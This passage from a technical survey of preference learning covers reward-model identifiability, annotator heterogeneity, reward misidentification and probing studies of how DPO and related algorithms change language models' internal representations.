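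Predicted distributions can therefore flag responses with conflicting labels. But comparisons can't uniquely identify response-specific noise, and a wide distribution could mean that annotators disagree or that each is unsure. In this experiment, the researchers already knew the dataset combined two sets of instructions.

### Finding groups in anonymous labels

One pair can't reveal how people differ, but many pairs together might. Suppose the population contains two groups, each with its own Bradley–Terry scores, and the first group makes up a share p of the population. Then

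P(A beats B) = p · sigmoid(gap in group 1) + (1 − p) · sigmoid(gap in group 2)

Statisticians call this a mixture model, and Fang and colleagues describe such models as "notoriously difficult to analyze". With n responses, each of the two groups has n − 1 unknown gaps, so there are 2n − 1 unknowns including p. Comparing every pair gives n(n − 1)/2 choice rates.

| Responses | Unknowns | Choice rates |
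|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 6 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |

Five responses are the fewest that give enough choice rates to solve for p and both groups' scores. Having enough rates doesn't guarantee a single solution, but in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proved that if people compare every pair among at least five responses, the rates determine p and both groups' scores, apart from which group comes first, for all but a set of populations with zero volume. Mathematicians call this generic identifiability. The set has zero volume in the same sense that a line on a sheet of paper has zero area.

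Their paper also gives an example of the exceptions. In one population, half the people score responses A and B at 2, and the other half score them at −2. In a second population, half the people score A at 2 and B at −2, and the other half do the reverse. Everyone in both populations scores all other responses at 0. People who like A also like B in the first population but dislike B in the second. Yet both populations choose each response 50% of the time in every pair, regardless of how many other responses they compare.

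Because of such exceptions, mixtures of Bradley–Terry models are not strictly identifiable, which would require a unique solution for every population. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (Zhao and Xia, 2019) shows which kinds of data meet this standard for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings in which people pick the best option, then the best of the rest, and so on. With two groups, pairwise comparisons don't guarantee a unique solution even if everyone also names their favourite of all the options, but rankings of four options at a time do, as do rankings of everyone's top three.

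Identifying more groups requires rankings of more options. Zhao, Piech and Xia (2016), in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, prove that k groups are not strictly identifiable from rankings of 2k − 1 or fewer options, even when everyone ranks all of them. They point to an earlier analysis of an Irish election that found four voting blocs among people ranking five candidates. Five candidates are too few to strictly identify four groups, so a different set of blocs might explain the votes equally well.

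The exceptions are rare, but populations close to one are also hard to tell apart in practice. If the groups in the example above make up 51% and 49% instead of half each, people choose B over a third response 50.8% of the time in the first population and 49.2% in the second. Detecting this difference would take about 4,000 comparisons of that one pair. When each prompt has only two responses, finding the groups also requires features shared between prompts.

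Choices among three responses can distinguish populations that pairwise choices can't. In the 50/50 version of the example, suppose people pick their favourite from A, B and a third response, C. They choose C 42.5% of the time in the first population, where half of them dislike both A and B, but only 11.7% of the time in the second, where nearly everyone likes either A or B.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis made the general case for such data in 2025. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) summarises their argument that, when groups have systematically different preferences, binary labels can mix the groups' signals so that they cannot be separated without further structure. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore call for "ternary" preferences, meaning judgments over three responses. This is different from adding "no preference" as a third possible answer about two responses,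 which identifies α but not who prefers what.

### What annotator identities add

Recording who gave each label takes less work than asking each question twice. Shirali and colleagues need only pairs of labels from the same person, which can be about different prompts. They train a model to predict the chance that one person gives a particular pair of answers, then apply it to two copies of the same comparison. This gives the covariance that repeated labels would have measured. They use it to estimate the variance of people's score gaps and correct the DPO loss. The correction is approximate, and it depends on the model generalising from pairs of different comparisons to pairs of identical ones.

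If every group labels every pair, a developer can recover the average score exactly by keeping only the pairs on which all groups agree. Suppose A's score minus B's is 2 in one group and −6 in another group of the same size. Both groups choose A 0.2% of the time and both choose B 11.9% of the time. Among these agreements, the log-odds of A are −4, the sum of the two gaps, so the average gap is −2. The method discards the other 88% of the data, where the groups disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, any loss that trains the language model directly and always finds the right answer must ignore every disagreement.

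The researchers tested the idea on HH-RLHF prompts with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length texts. Training on labels that all three groups agreed on raised the share of test pairs on which the reward model matched the average score from 89.6% to 93.9%. For DPO, the share rose from 67.4% to 71.7%. But to build the training set, the researchers resampled the simulated labels for each pair until all three groups agreed, which would be expensive with real people.

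Another approach is to learn a separate scoring function for each person. Few annotators supply enough comparisons to fit a separate weight for every entry in the hidden vector. *LoRe* (2025) and *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) therefore learn a small set of features that everyone shares and give each person a few weights on them:

score for person u = w_u1 · feature 1 + w_u2 · feature 2 + …

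Such a model is called low-rank because a few features account for everyone's scores. For a new user, LoRe keeps the features fixed and learns only that user's weights, so a few comparisons may be enough.

The labels can identify each person's scores, up to the usual zero points, but not the features and weights separately. Suppose the features are accuracy and brevity, and two people have these scoring functions:

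- Person 1: 3 × accuracy + 1 × brevity
- Person 2: 1 × accuracy + 3 × brevity

The features could equally well be the sum (accuracy + brevity) and the difference (accuracy − brevity). Person 1 then has weights of 2 and 1, and Person 2 has weights of 2 and −1. When the features are accuracy and brevity, both people like both features to different degrees, but when they are the sum and difference, the two people agree about the sum and want opposite things from the difference. Both descriptions give every response the same scores, so no amount of preference data can distinguish them.

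Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* that this holds for any invertible change of features. Such a change can make a single learned feature resemble almost any concept without altering any prediction. They therefore interpret only each person's combined direction and the direction everyone shares, neither of which depends on the choice of features.

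Their method splits each person's weights into a shared part and a personal part. They applied it to 1,029 people from PRISM and 200 from Community Alignment, a dataset collected in five countries. On Community Alignment, the shared part predicted held-out choices about 3 percentage points better than the original reward model, which got 64% right. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points on average. Even people with more than 250 comparisons gained nothing from their personal parts. Adapting to a new user from five comparisons lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. On both datasets, a direction fitted to another person, chosen at random, predicted someone's choices about as well as the direction fitted to that person.

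These results also cast doubt on earlier reports of large gains. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code formatted chosen responses as plain text but rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks. A model could therefore identify the rejected response from its punctuation. After they corrected the formatting, LoRe's accuracy on held-out pairs fell from about 98% to 59%, no better than the original reward model's.

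The method can find personal differences when they are strong. For simulated people with conflicting tastes, each person's own direction predicted 91% of their choices, compared with 52% for a single shared direction. When Eldagla and colleagues planted opposite preferences in two groups of PRISM users, personal directions reached 88% and the shared one 57%. The real differences may be weaker than the planted ones, or the method may be unable to represent them. The personal weights act on frozen hidden vectors from a reward model trained to score each response the same way for everyone. If that training removed the features on which people differ, no choice of weights could recover them.

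## Does fitting comparisons determine the features inside the network?

A score head can use only what the hidden vector contains. When developers train the whole network, the comparisons shape the hidden vector too, so a good fit might seem to show which features the network has learned. It does not. If h is a response's hidden vector and w is the score head's list of weights, the score is w · h. The Bradley–Terry loss for a comparison of A with B then depends on

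w · (h_A − h_B)

and on nothing else in the network.

### Different hidden vectors, same scores

Suppose a reward model's hidden vector has two entries, accuracy and length, with weights 3 and −1. If A is ahead of B by 1 on accuracy and 2 on length, the score gap is 3 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 1, and the model predicts that people choose A 73.1% of the time. Another network stores accuracy plus length in its first entry and length in its second. There, A and B differ by (3, 2), and weights of 3 and −4 give the same score gap, 3 × 3 − 4 × 2 = 1.

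The two networks give the same result for every possible pair of responses, so no comparison can distinguish them. But anyone who looked at the weight on the length entry would think the second network penalises length four times as heavily as the first.

The same trick works for any invertible matrix M, meaning any linear mixing of the entries that can be undone:

(M⁻ᵀw) · (Mh) = w · h

The score head's new weights, M⁻ᵀw (the transposed inverse of M applied to w), cancel the change to the hidden vector.

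Networks that produce the same scores can differ by more than linear mixing. A third network could store the final score in its first entry, with a weight of 1, and anything in its second, with a weight of 0. The second entry might count commas or always be zero. Comparisons therefore can't determine whether the network represents accuracy and length separately from the score. In a hidden vector with 4,096 entries, they constrain one combination of entries and leave 4,095 independent directions unconstrained.

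Liu and colleagues note that even when the hidden vectors are fixed, an entry that never differs within a pair can have any weight without changing how well the model fits the data. Suppose one entry records whether an answer is in the same language as the question, and every answer in the dataset is. Weights of 5 and −5 then fit equally well, so the trained model could give an answer in the wrong language a very high score or a very low one.

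### What linear identifiability requires

Other kinds of training constrain hidden vectors much more tightly. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied networks that choose among options with probabilities proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)), where f(x) is the hidden vector for the input x and g(y) is a vector for the option y. Ordinary language models work this way, with the text so far as the input and the possible next tokens as the options. Under a condition on the options, two such networks that give the same probabilities must have hidden vectors related by one invertible linear map:

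f′(x) = A f(x)

This property is called linear identifiability. To prove it, Roeder and colleagues start from the log-odds between two options, which are (g(y₁) − g(y₂)) · f(x). Networks with equal probabilities have equal log-odds, so each pair of options gives one linear equation connecting f′(x) with f(x). If the hidden vector has M entries, M independent equations are enough to solve for f′(x), and getting them from a fixed list takes at least M + 1 options. A language model with a 4,096-entry hidden vector and tens of thousands of tokens to choose from has more than enough options.

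A reward model doesn't have enough options for the theorem to apply. In the same notation, its input is a prompt with two responses, its hidden vector is h_A − h_B, and its options are "A wins" and "B wins", whose vectors differ by w. That gives one equation, but 4,096 are needed. Two options are enough only if M is 1, and then the theorem gives only the score gap, which the choice rates already determine.

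The theorem's condition is not met because every comparison goes through the same w. Comparing only two options at a time is not itself an obstacle, since the theorem lets the pair of options change while the input stays the same. A model that scored responses by multiplying a prompt vector by a response vector could in principle meet the condition, given enough different comparisons for each prompt.

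The theorem assumes unlimited data and identical probabilities, but Roeder and colleagues found that trained networks come close to what it predicts. They trained two word-prediction networks separately on the same text, and a linear map brought one network's hidden vectors close to the other's. The match improved with more data, larger networks and longer training.

Linear identifiability still doesn't determine individual features. An invertible linear map converts the hidden vectors of the network that stores accuracy and length into those of the network that stores their sum and length, so the two networks are equivalent under the theorem. The theorem does suggest that much of a reward model's hidden vector comes from next-token prediction. Developers start with a language model whose hidden vectors this training has already constrained, and the comparisons then adjust them.

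### When quality and length go together

Suppose researchers know that the hidden vector has exactly two entries, quality and length. In every training pair, one response is higher by 1 on both, and annotators choose it 95% of the time. The score gap must then be about 3, so the two weights must add up to about 3. The table shows the results for a new pair in which the better response is shorter by 1.

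| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Predicted choice of the better response in training pairs | Predicted choice of the better response when it is shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 95% | 95% |
| 0 | 3 | 95% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 95% | 50% |

All three models have the same loss, and collecting more pairs of the same kind would not change that.

Training still settles on one pair of weights. If only the score head learns and its weights start at zero, gradient descent changes both equally, and both end at 1.5. But this result depends on the units. If the network records the length difference as 3 instead of 1, the length weight grows three times as fast as the other and ends at 0.9, while the other ends at 0.3. The model then gives the better but shorter response only an 8% chance of winning. A property the network records in larger numbers has more influence on the score, regardless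 of what the annotators cared about.

If responses differed only in quality and length, a few pairs in which the better response is shorter would be enough to tell whether people care about length as well as quality. In ten such pairs, people who care only about quality would choose the better response nine or ten times, and people who care equally about quality and length would choose it about five times. Real responses differ in many more ways, and for every two properties that usually go together, the data needs comparisons in which they don't.

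Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat this as a problem of causal inference. The texts an annotator sees are the treatment, the choice is the outcome, and the aim is to predict what the annotator would have chosen after seeing different texts. No dataset covers all possible texts, so they assume that a limited set of features captures everything about a text that affects its reward. They also need latent positivity, meaning that every combination of those features has some chance of appearing in the data. Perfectly correlated features violate this condition, so their effects can't be separated. Even when the condition holds, separating the effects of strongly correlated features takes a lot of data, as with completeness and conciseness, since complete answers are rarely short.

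The effect of a feature can also depend on the prompt. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that a summary should usually be more concise than creative writing, so the data have to include concise and wordy responses to both kinds of request.

People who write their own prompts introduce a different kind of confounding. Medical experts tend to ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained on their choices may learn that niche medical questions should be answered with jargon, even though a patient asking the same question would want plain language. If the data don't include who is asking, collecting more of the same conversations won't correct this.

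### Accurate on test pairs, wrong elsewhere

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, an early systematic study of the problem, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for simulated robots on 52,326 comparisons labelled according to a known true reward. They then trained one robot to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

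| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the robots trained on the learned reward scored higher on that reward than the robots trained on the true reward, so they did not fail for lack of training.

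In the feeding task, nearly all the training examples showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient's face, so its distance from the mouth and its position value in front of the mouth shrank together. The reward model learned to favour lower position values and gave even higher rewards to values below zero, which were behind the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head. The learned reward ranked nearly all the test pairs the same way as the true reward, but the two differed on the behaviour that training produced.

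In the reaching task, Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs, such as the angles and speeds of the robot's joints, greatly improved the result. Across their experiments, accuracy on held-out comparisons poorly predicted how well the robot would perform.

For text, nobody has a true reward to check against. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, instead examined which comparisons a reward model predicts correctly only after training on them. For each of two datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, they trained a reward model based on Llama-3.2-1B on 25 different subsets. Each comparison was included in 20 runs and held out of the other five. If the predicted probability of the right answer is much higher in the 20 runs than in the five, the reward model has memorised the comparison. Verhoeven and colleagues then looked for properties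 of the comparisons that predicted memorisation.

In PRISM, 21 language models wrote the responses. The reward models were not given the name of the model behind each response, but authorship was still one of the strongest predictors of how well they performed. They tended to give higher scores to responses from the models that people usually preferred, presumably because they recognised the style. When someone preferred a response from a less popular model, the reward models often ranked the pair correctly only if they had trained on it. They also did worse when both responses came from the same model, even on comparisons in their training data.

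In Community Alignment, both responses in a pair come from the same model, so reward models can't predict the preferred response from which model wrote it. The reward models did much worse on held-out comparisons from people with at most a secondary education. These people didn't differ from the others in English proficiency or choice of topics, but nearly all of them had joined in a second round of recruitment. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had memorised something specific to how the dataset was collected.

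The reward models also predicted wins for longer responses and for responses that did what the user asked. In PRISM, the comparisons that needed the most memorisation often had very short preferred responses, sometimes a single word.

These findings are associations. The measured properties explained between 33% and 63% of the variation, and the estimates are noisy because each comparison had only five held-out runs. A smaller experiment with a larger model gave similar results. Favouring a popular model's style isn't necessarily a mistake, since that style goes with better answers in PRISM, but it becomes a mistake when another model copies the style without the quality. The formatting error in LoRe's code created a similar shortcut.

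### What probes find in reward models

To find out which features a reward model contains, researchers have to look at its activations. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark for this, MRMBench, in *Probing Preference Representations*. They freeze a reward model and train a linear probe on its final hidden vector to predict whether a response is, for example, harmful or harmless. The labels come from existing datasets and cover six qualities. The table compares FsfairX, a reward model that gives a single score, with a baseline built on the same language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

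| Quality | Baseline | FsfairX |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 77.1% | 83.2% |
| Helpfulness | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Correctness | 61.8% | 69.8% |
| Coherence | 62.8% | 68.8% |
| Complexity | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| Verbosity | 78.3% | 79.5% |

The probes did better on FsfairX for every quality, but most of the information was already in the baseline. It's unclear how much of the gain comes from preference training, because Huo and colleagues describe their baselines as trained on preference data too, although they contrast these baselines with models trained on large amounts of it.

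Some of the probes may have learned very little. Five reward models built on Llama, Mistral and Gemma all scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, and two unrelated models scored exactly 54.5% on harmlessness. Scores would match like this if the probes gave every response the same label.

A linear probe works equally well after any invertible linear change to the hidden vector, because the probe's weights can undo the change just as the score head's can. Its accuracy doesn't depend on how the network mixes its features. But a probe may detect verbosity in a reward model even when verbosity doesn't affect the score.

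Huo and colleagues group the hidden vectors of labelled responses into clusters for each quality to find out which qualities a particular score relies on. They then measure a new response's distance from the centre of each cluster and interpret a small distance as reliance on that quality. Unlike the accuracy of a linear probe, these distances change when the vectors' entries are mixed or stretched. If one entry is doubled and the weight on it is halved, every score stays the same, but a different cluster may be nearest. The distances can still help flag unusual responses. When the researchers excluded responses far from every cluster from PPO training, the language model's win rate rose from 57.3% to 62.5%. Excluding the same number at random lowered it to 54.3%.

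They also found that reward models with more accurate probes produced better language models, with correlations above 0.8 for each quality. The ten reward models in this test were built on two language models and trained on 50,000 to 400,000 comparisons, so more data may have improved both the probes and the language models.

A developer can also build named features into the reward model. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) describes ArmoRM, which has 19 score heads for qualities such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. Its developers kept the network frozen and fitted the heads by linear regression on labels from eight datasets. Each head is therefore a linear probe, and its output contributes to the final score.

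ArmoRM's 19 heads have different names but may not measure 19 separate features. Their scores are strongly correlated, so a response that scores high on helpfulness usually scores high on correctness too. This can happen even if the heads' weight vectors are perpendicular. If one head's score depends only on the first entry of the hidden vector and another's only on the second, the scores will still rise and fall together when the two entries do. If every labeled response is either both helpful and correct or neither, the labels can't show whether a head has learned the quality it is named after.

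The preference between two responses can also settle at different depths in different reward models. *reward-lens* (2026) measures how many layers this takes. For pairs used to test verbosity, the preference settled on average 93% of the way through Skywork-Reward, which has a single score head, and 68% of the way through ArmoRM. Both models have 32 layers and derive from Llama 3, but they differ in their training data as well as their score heads. The comparison therefore can't show whether the same training data would lead two networks to different features.

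### Lost distinctions and unfittable disagreement

Comparisons do put one demand on the hidden vector. If two responses have the same hidden vector, they get the same score, however differently people feel about them. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, work out what this costs. They start from the excess loss, which is how much higher a reward model's loss is than that of a model that predicts every choice rate exactly. Let p be the true choice rate for a pair of responses, pooled over annotators, and let p̃ be the average of p over all the pairs that the hidden vectors can't tell apart from it. Then

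excess loss = average KL(p ‖ p̃) + average KL(p̃ ‖ sigmoid(score gap))

Dong and colleagues call the first term the embedding loss. It measures the information lost when the network gives different responses the same hidden vector. The second term, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining choice rates are from any that the scores can produce. With the best possible scores, it is zero if the log-odds of the choice rates p̃ sum to zero around every loop.

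They illustrate the split with the two-in-three cycle. The responses have two yes-or-no features: A is (1, 0), B is (0, 1) and C is (1, 1). If the hidden vector contains only the first feature, it is the same for A and C. A beats B two-thirds of the time and C beats B one-third of the time, so on average they beat B 50% of the time. A against C also averages to 50%, so the cycle is no longer visible. If the hidden vector contains both features, it is different for each response, but no scores can reproduce the cycle. With the best scores in each case, the excess loss per comparison splits as follows.

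| Features in the hidden vector | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.057 | 0 | 0.057 |
| Both | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

Adding the second feature moves the loss from one column to the other and leaves the total unchanged. A researcher who saw only the total couldn't tell which of the two networks produced it.

Dong and colleagues prove lower bounds for both terms. As the features become richer, with each new set keeping all the old distinctions and adding some, the bound on the embedding loss never rises and a bound on the agreement cost never falls. They conclude that a reward model can have too few or too many features, and that the best number depends on the dataset. A similar result holds for DPO.

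They tested this on simulated preferences, joke ratings, sushi rankings, and people's judgments of chatbot conversations. For the real data, they used general-purpose sentence encoders rather than the hidden vectors of trained reward models. As they added dimensions, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose, and the total was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

The split is exact, but the case against rich features is weaker than it may seem. A score head with no restrictions can ignore a new distinction and give the same scores as before, so adding features can never raise the total if the head fits the choice rates as well as possible. Where the total did rise, something else must be the cause, such as an incomplete fit or limits on the scores. In the DPO experiments, the researchers averaged a fixed set of implicit scores within each group of indistinguishable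 responses instead of refitting the scores for each set of features. This can leave the total higher than it needs to be.

Dong and colleagues also study repeated training, in which each round updates the features and scores and then makes high-scoring responses more common. They prove that neither the error from lost distinctions nor the share of cycles is guaranteed to shrink from round to round. The process can settle only when all responses still in use have the same score. In a ten-round simulation, the total excess loss grew.

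### Comparisons that vary one attribute

Developers can remove some of the ambiguity by choosing which responses to compare. In the quality and length example, ordinary pairs determine only that the two weights add up to 3. If a developer adds pairs in which one response is better by 1 but shorter by 1, and annotators choose it 88.1% of the time, then the weight on quality minus the weight on length is 2. The weights must therefore be 2.5 and 0.5. Pairs that differ only in length would measure the weight on length directly, since annotators with these preferences would choose a response that is longer by 1 62.2% of the time.

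Li and Xu (2026), in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model*, give the exact condition under which choice rates determine all the weights in a model whose score is a weighted sum of known features. The difference vectors of the compared pairs must point in as many independent directions as there are unknown weights. In one of their examples, four options have features (0, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing the first option with the second gives the sum of the two weights, and comparing the third with the fourth gives their difference. These two comparisons determine both weights, even though no comparison links the two pairs, because the same weights apply to all four options. If each option had its own separate score, the comparisons would not determine how the scores in one pair relate to those in the other.

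Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend targeted interventions of this kind, in which researchers change a chosen feature of a response. Such pairs are hard to write because a longer version of an answer usually contains more information as well as more words. If a language model writes all the longer versions, they may also share its style, and the reward model could learn to recognise the style instead of the length. Asking the language model to rewrite both responses would reduce that risk.

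The pairs also have to cover different kinds of prompt, because people may like extra length in a story and dislike it in a summary. Developers can use pairs for testing as well as training. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest testing reward models on responses from language models, or choices from user groups, that were absent from the training data.

Designed pairs can establish how much a score depends on length, but not how the network represents length. A network that stores accuracy and length could score every pair a developer might write identically to one that stores length and the sum of accuracy and length, so telling them apart requires measuring their activations.

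## What does preference training change inside a language model?

Activations from a trained model show what it represents now, but some of those representations may predate the preference training. Suppose annotators reward caution, as in the South African president example, and the model gives cautious answers more often after DPO. DPO may have created a representation of caution, strengthened an existing one so that it stands out more clearly in the activations, or left the representation unchanged and altered only its effect on the output.

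A toy network illustrates the last possibility. One entry in its activations is 1 for a cautious answer and 0 for a blunt one. At first this entry has a weight of 0 in the log-odds of writing the cautious answer, so the network writes each answer half the time. If training raises the weight to 1, the network writes the cautious answer 73.1% of the time. Training doesn't change the entry itself, so a probe reads it equally well before and after.

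### Comparing checkpoints

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. To find out what preference training did, a researcher needs the pretrained checkpoint, the instruction-tuned one (fine-tuned on example answers) and the preference-trained one. The researcher could train a new probe on each, using the same pairs of responses, and might get results like these invented ones.

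| What happened | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned | Preference-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training created the representation | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Preference training strengthened it | 65% | 65% | 80% |
| Preference training changed only its use | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Instruction tuning created it | 50% | 80% | 80% |

The last column is the same in every row, so probing only the finished model can't distinguish these histories. Probes also can't show whether training changed how the model uses a representation. To test that, the researcher has to steer each checkpoint along the same direction and compare the effects on its output.

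A probe detects that training has strengthened a signal only if the signal grows relative to other variation. Suppose cautious answers exceed blunt ones in some entry by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 1 across pairs. A probe then picks the cautious answer 84% of the time. If training doubles only the average difference, the probe's accuracy rises to 98%. If training also doubles the variation, accuracy stays at 84%, even though the entry may now affect the output twice as much.

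Even a clear rise in probe accuracy between the last two checkpoints might come from the extra text the model saw. Repeating the training with shuffled preference labels would show how much of the rise the text alone produces. A probe accuracy of 50% in the pretrained model doesn't prove that the information was absent, because the network could hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### What pretrained models already contain

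In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) probed pretrained models and the same models after instruction tuning and preference training. They usually trained each probe on 500 labelled comparisons. The table shows how often the probes picked the preferred response in held-out pairs.

| Model | Dataset | Pretrained | Preference-trained |
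|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | HH-RLHF | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | UltraFeedback | 62.6% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Nectar | 77.7% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HH-RLHF | 61.5% | 61.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | 60.2% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Nectar | 79.0% | 80.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | HH-RLHF | 57.7% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | UltraFeedback | 62.1% | 60.0% |
| Qwen 3 0.6B | Nectar | 75.3% | 76.3% |

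Probe accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 points after the later training, and no accuracy changed by more than 2.1 points, which is within the margins of error. The choice of dataset affected accuracy far more. On HH-RLHF, annotators agree only about 63% of the time, so a probe could hardly do much better than these did.

Memorised labels cannot fully explain the probes' accuracy, because Llama 2 came out four months before Nectar and a probe on its activations still reached 78.3%. It is less clear which properties of the responses the probes detect. Galatolo and Beloucif examined the errors on Nectar and found that the chosen and rejected responses differed in length. They suggest training on pairs of similar length to avoid this bias. If length accounts for part of the accuracy, that would help explain why pretrained models do so well, since a model can represent length without any notion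 of quality.

The reported standardised difference between the activations for chosen and rejected responses is also very large (Cohen's d of 2.63 to 3.75). On a single axis, a d of 2.63 would let a probe classify about 90% of individual responses correctly, so the figure presumably adds up small differences across many dimensions. The probe accuracies are a better guide to how well the activations separate chosen from rejected responses.

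Small models often can't express the preferences that a probe can read from them. When asked to choose the better response, an instruction-tuned Qwen 3 0.6B matched the labels about 50% of the time on all three datasets. The comparison favours the probe, which had learned from 500 labels, while the model had only a written rubric. But automatically optimising the prompt changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Qwen 3 14B reached 89.9% on Nectar and 71.2% on UltraFeedback, but scored below chance on HH-RLHF.

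The practical aim was to reduce annotation. Probes trained on 500 preference labels annotated up to 50,000 more pairs for preference training. On HH-RLHF, with another language model as judge, training on these pairs beat DPO on the 500 original labels alone for four of five models. DPO on original labels matched this performance with somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 labels.

Alignment may also hide some preferences. For PRISM, whose annotators come from many countries, the centres of the chosen and rejected activations were clearly apart in the pretrained Llama 3.2 1B but much closer together in the aligned version. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that alignment erases preferences that differ from those the model was aligned to. Their evidence is the distance between centres in two-dimensional plots, which can shrink even if a probe could still separate the responses using the full activations.

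### Six algorithms compared

Companies release finished models without a matching copy for each training method. Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, therefore did the preference training themselves, on three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. Besides PPO and DPO, they used four other algorithms:

- SimPO works like DPO but has no reference model, and trains for a fixed lead in average log-probability per token.
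- ORPO adds a penalty, based on the odds of the two responses, to ordinary fine-tuning.
- GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt.
- KTO learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable.

All six used versions of UltraFeedback. The researchers trained a linear probe at every layer on difference vectors from 10,000 pairs of responses. Chosen and rejected responses were easiest to separate in the early-middle or middle-late layers. The best layer sometimes changed after training. In Llama, it was layer 11 before training, 13 after DPO or GRPO, 24 after KTO and 25 after ORPO. The table gives the accuracy at the best layer.

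| Algorithm | SmolLM3-3B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 76.6% | 84.4% | 89.0% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 84.7% | 89.0% |
| SimPO | 76.6% | 84.6% | 89.1% |
| DPO | 76.7% | 80.3% | 84.7% |
| ORPO | 76.9% | 78.6% | 85.4% |
| GRPO | 81.8% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| KTO | 92.2% | 95.8% | 97.0% |

DPO, SimPO and ORPO train directly on preference pairs, and none raised accuracy by more than 0.3 points in any model. DPO and ORPO lowered it in Llama and Qwen. The largest gains came from KTO, which doesn't use pairs.

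The gains for KTO and GRPO need some caution. Each algorithm used a version of UltraFeedback that suited it, and the probe's pairs came from that version, so KTO's pairs may have been easier. This is less likely to explain GRPO's gain, because PPO used the same version as GRPO and gained nothing. Cross-validation kept the test pairs out of the probe's training data, but the language model may have trained on them and memorised which response was better. The paper also describes its method inconsistently. The main text says that the activations come from the last token of each response, but the appendix says they come from the last token of the prompt, where both responses would have identical activations.

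The models in the "before training" row had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment shows the effect of a further round of preference training, but not whether the information came from pretraining or instruction tuning.

Sinha and colleagues trained crosscoders, which describe the activations of two models with a shared list of features. A crosscoder can show whether a feature is present in both models, is weaker in one, or points in a different direction in each. Most features were still present after training with any of the six algorithms, but DPO rotated many of them and ORPO weakened many. Sinha and colleagues propose that these changes explain why accuracy fell.

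Rotation can't fully explain the drop in probe accuracy. If all the features rotate together, a newly trained probe can learn the rotated directions and be just as accurate. Its accuracy falls only if features that used to be distinct start to overlap, or if other variation grows along the same directions. The crosscoders also provide limited evidence, since 94% to 97% of their features were inactive by the end of training.

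The probe results also didn't track how well the models answered questions. On MT-Bench, where a language model grades answers, KTO changed Llama's score from 6.33 to 6.31 despite the large gain in probe accuracy. DPO raised the score to 6.45 although probe accuracy fell. ORPO lowered both probe accuracy and the score, which fell to 2.12. The score changes from KTO and DPO are small and could be noise. Sinha and colleagues didn't intervene on the activations, so their results can't show which features drive the output.

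### Toxic features after DPO

In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) trained a probe that recognised toxic text from the activations of GPT-2 medium, a small pretrained model, with 94% accuracy. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations lowered the toxicity score of the model's output from 0.453 to 0.245, so activity along that direction affects what the model writes.

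They then looked for the neurons responsible. Each neuron in the relevant part of a layer adds a fixed vector to the activation, multiplied by how active the neuron is. Some of these vectors pointed in the toxic direction and made insults and swear words more likely. After DPO the toxicity score was 0.208, but the vectors had hardly changed, with a cosine similarity to the originals above 0.99 (1 means identical directions). Small changes to many earlier weights had shifted the activations so that the toxic neurons became less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO bypasses the capability to write toxic text rather than removing it.

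Later work confirmed that the weights barely change, but found that the toxic neurons explain only a small part of the effect. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the 256 most toxic neurons in four pretrained models to the average activity they have after DPO, and changed nothing else. This reproduced 24% of DPO's reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2.5% in Gemma-2-2B.

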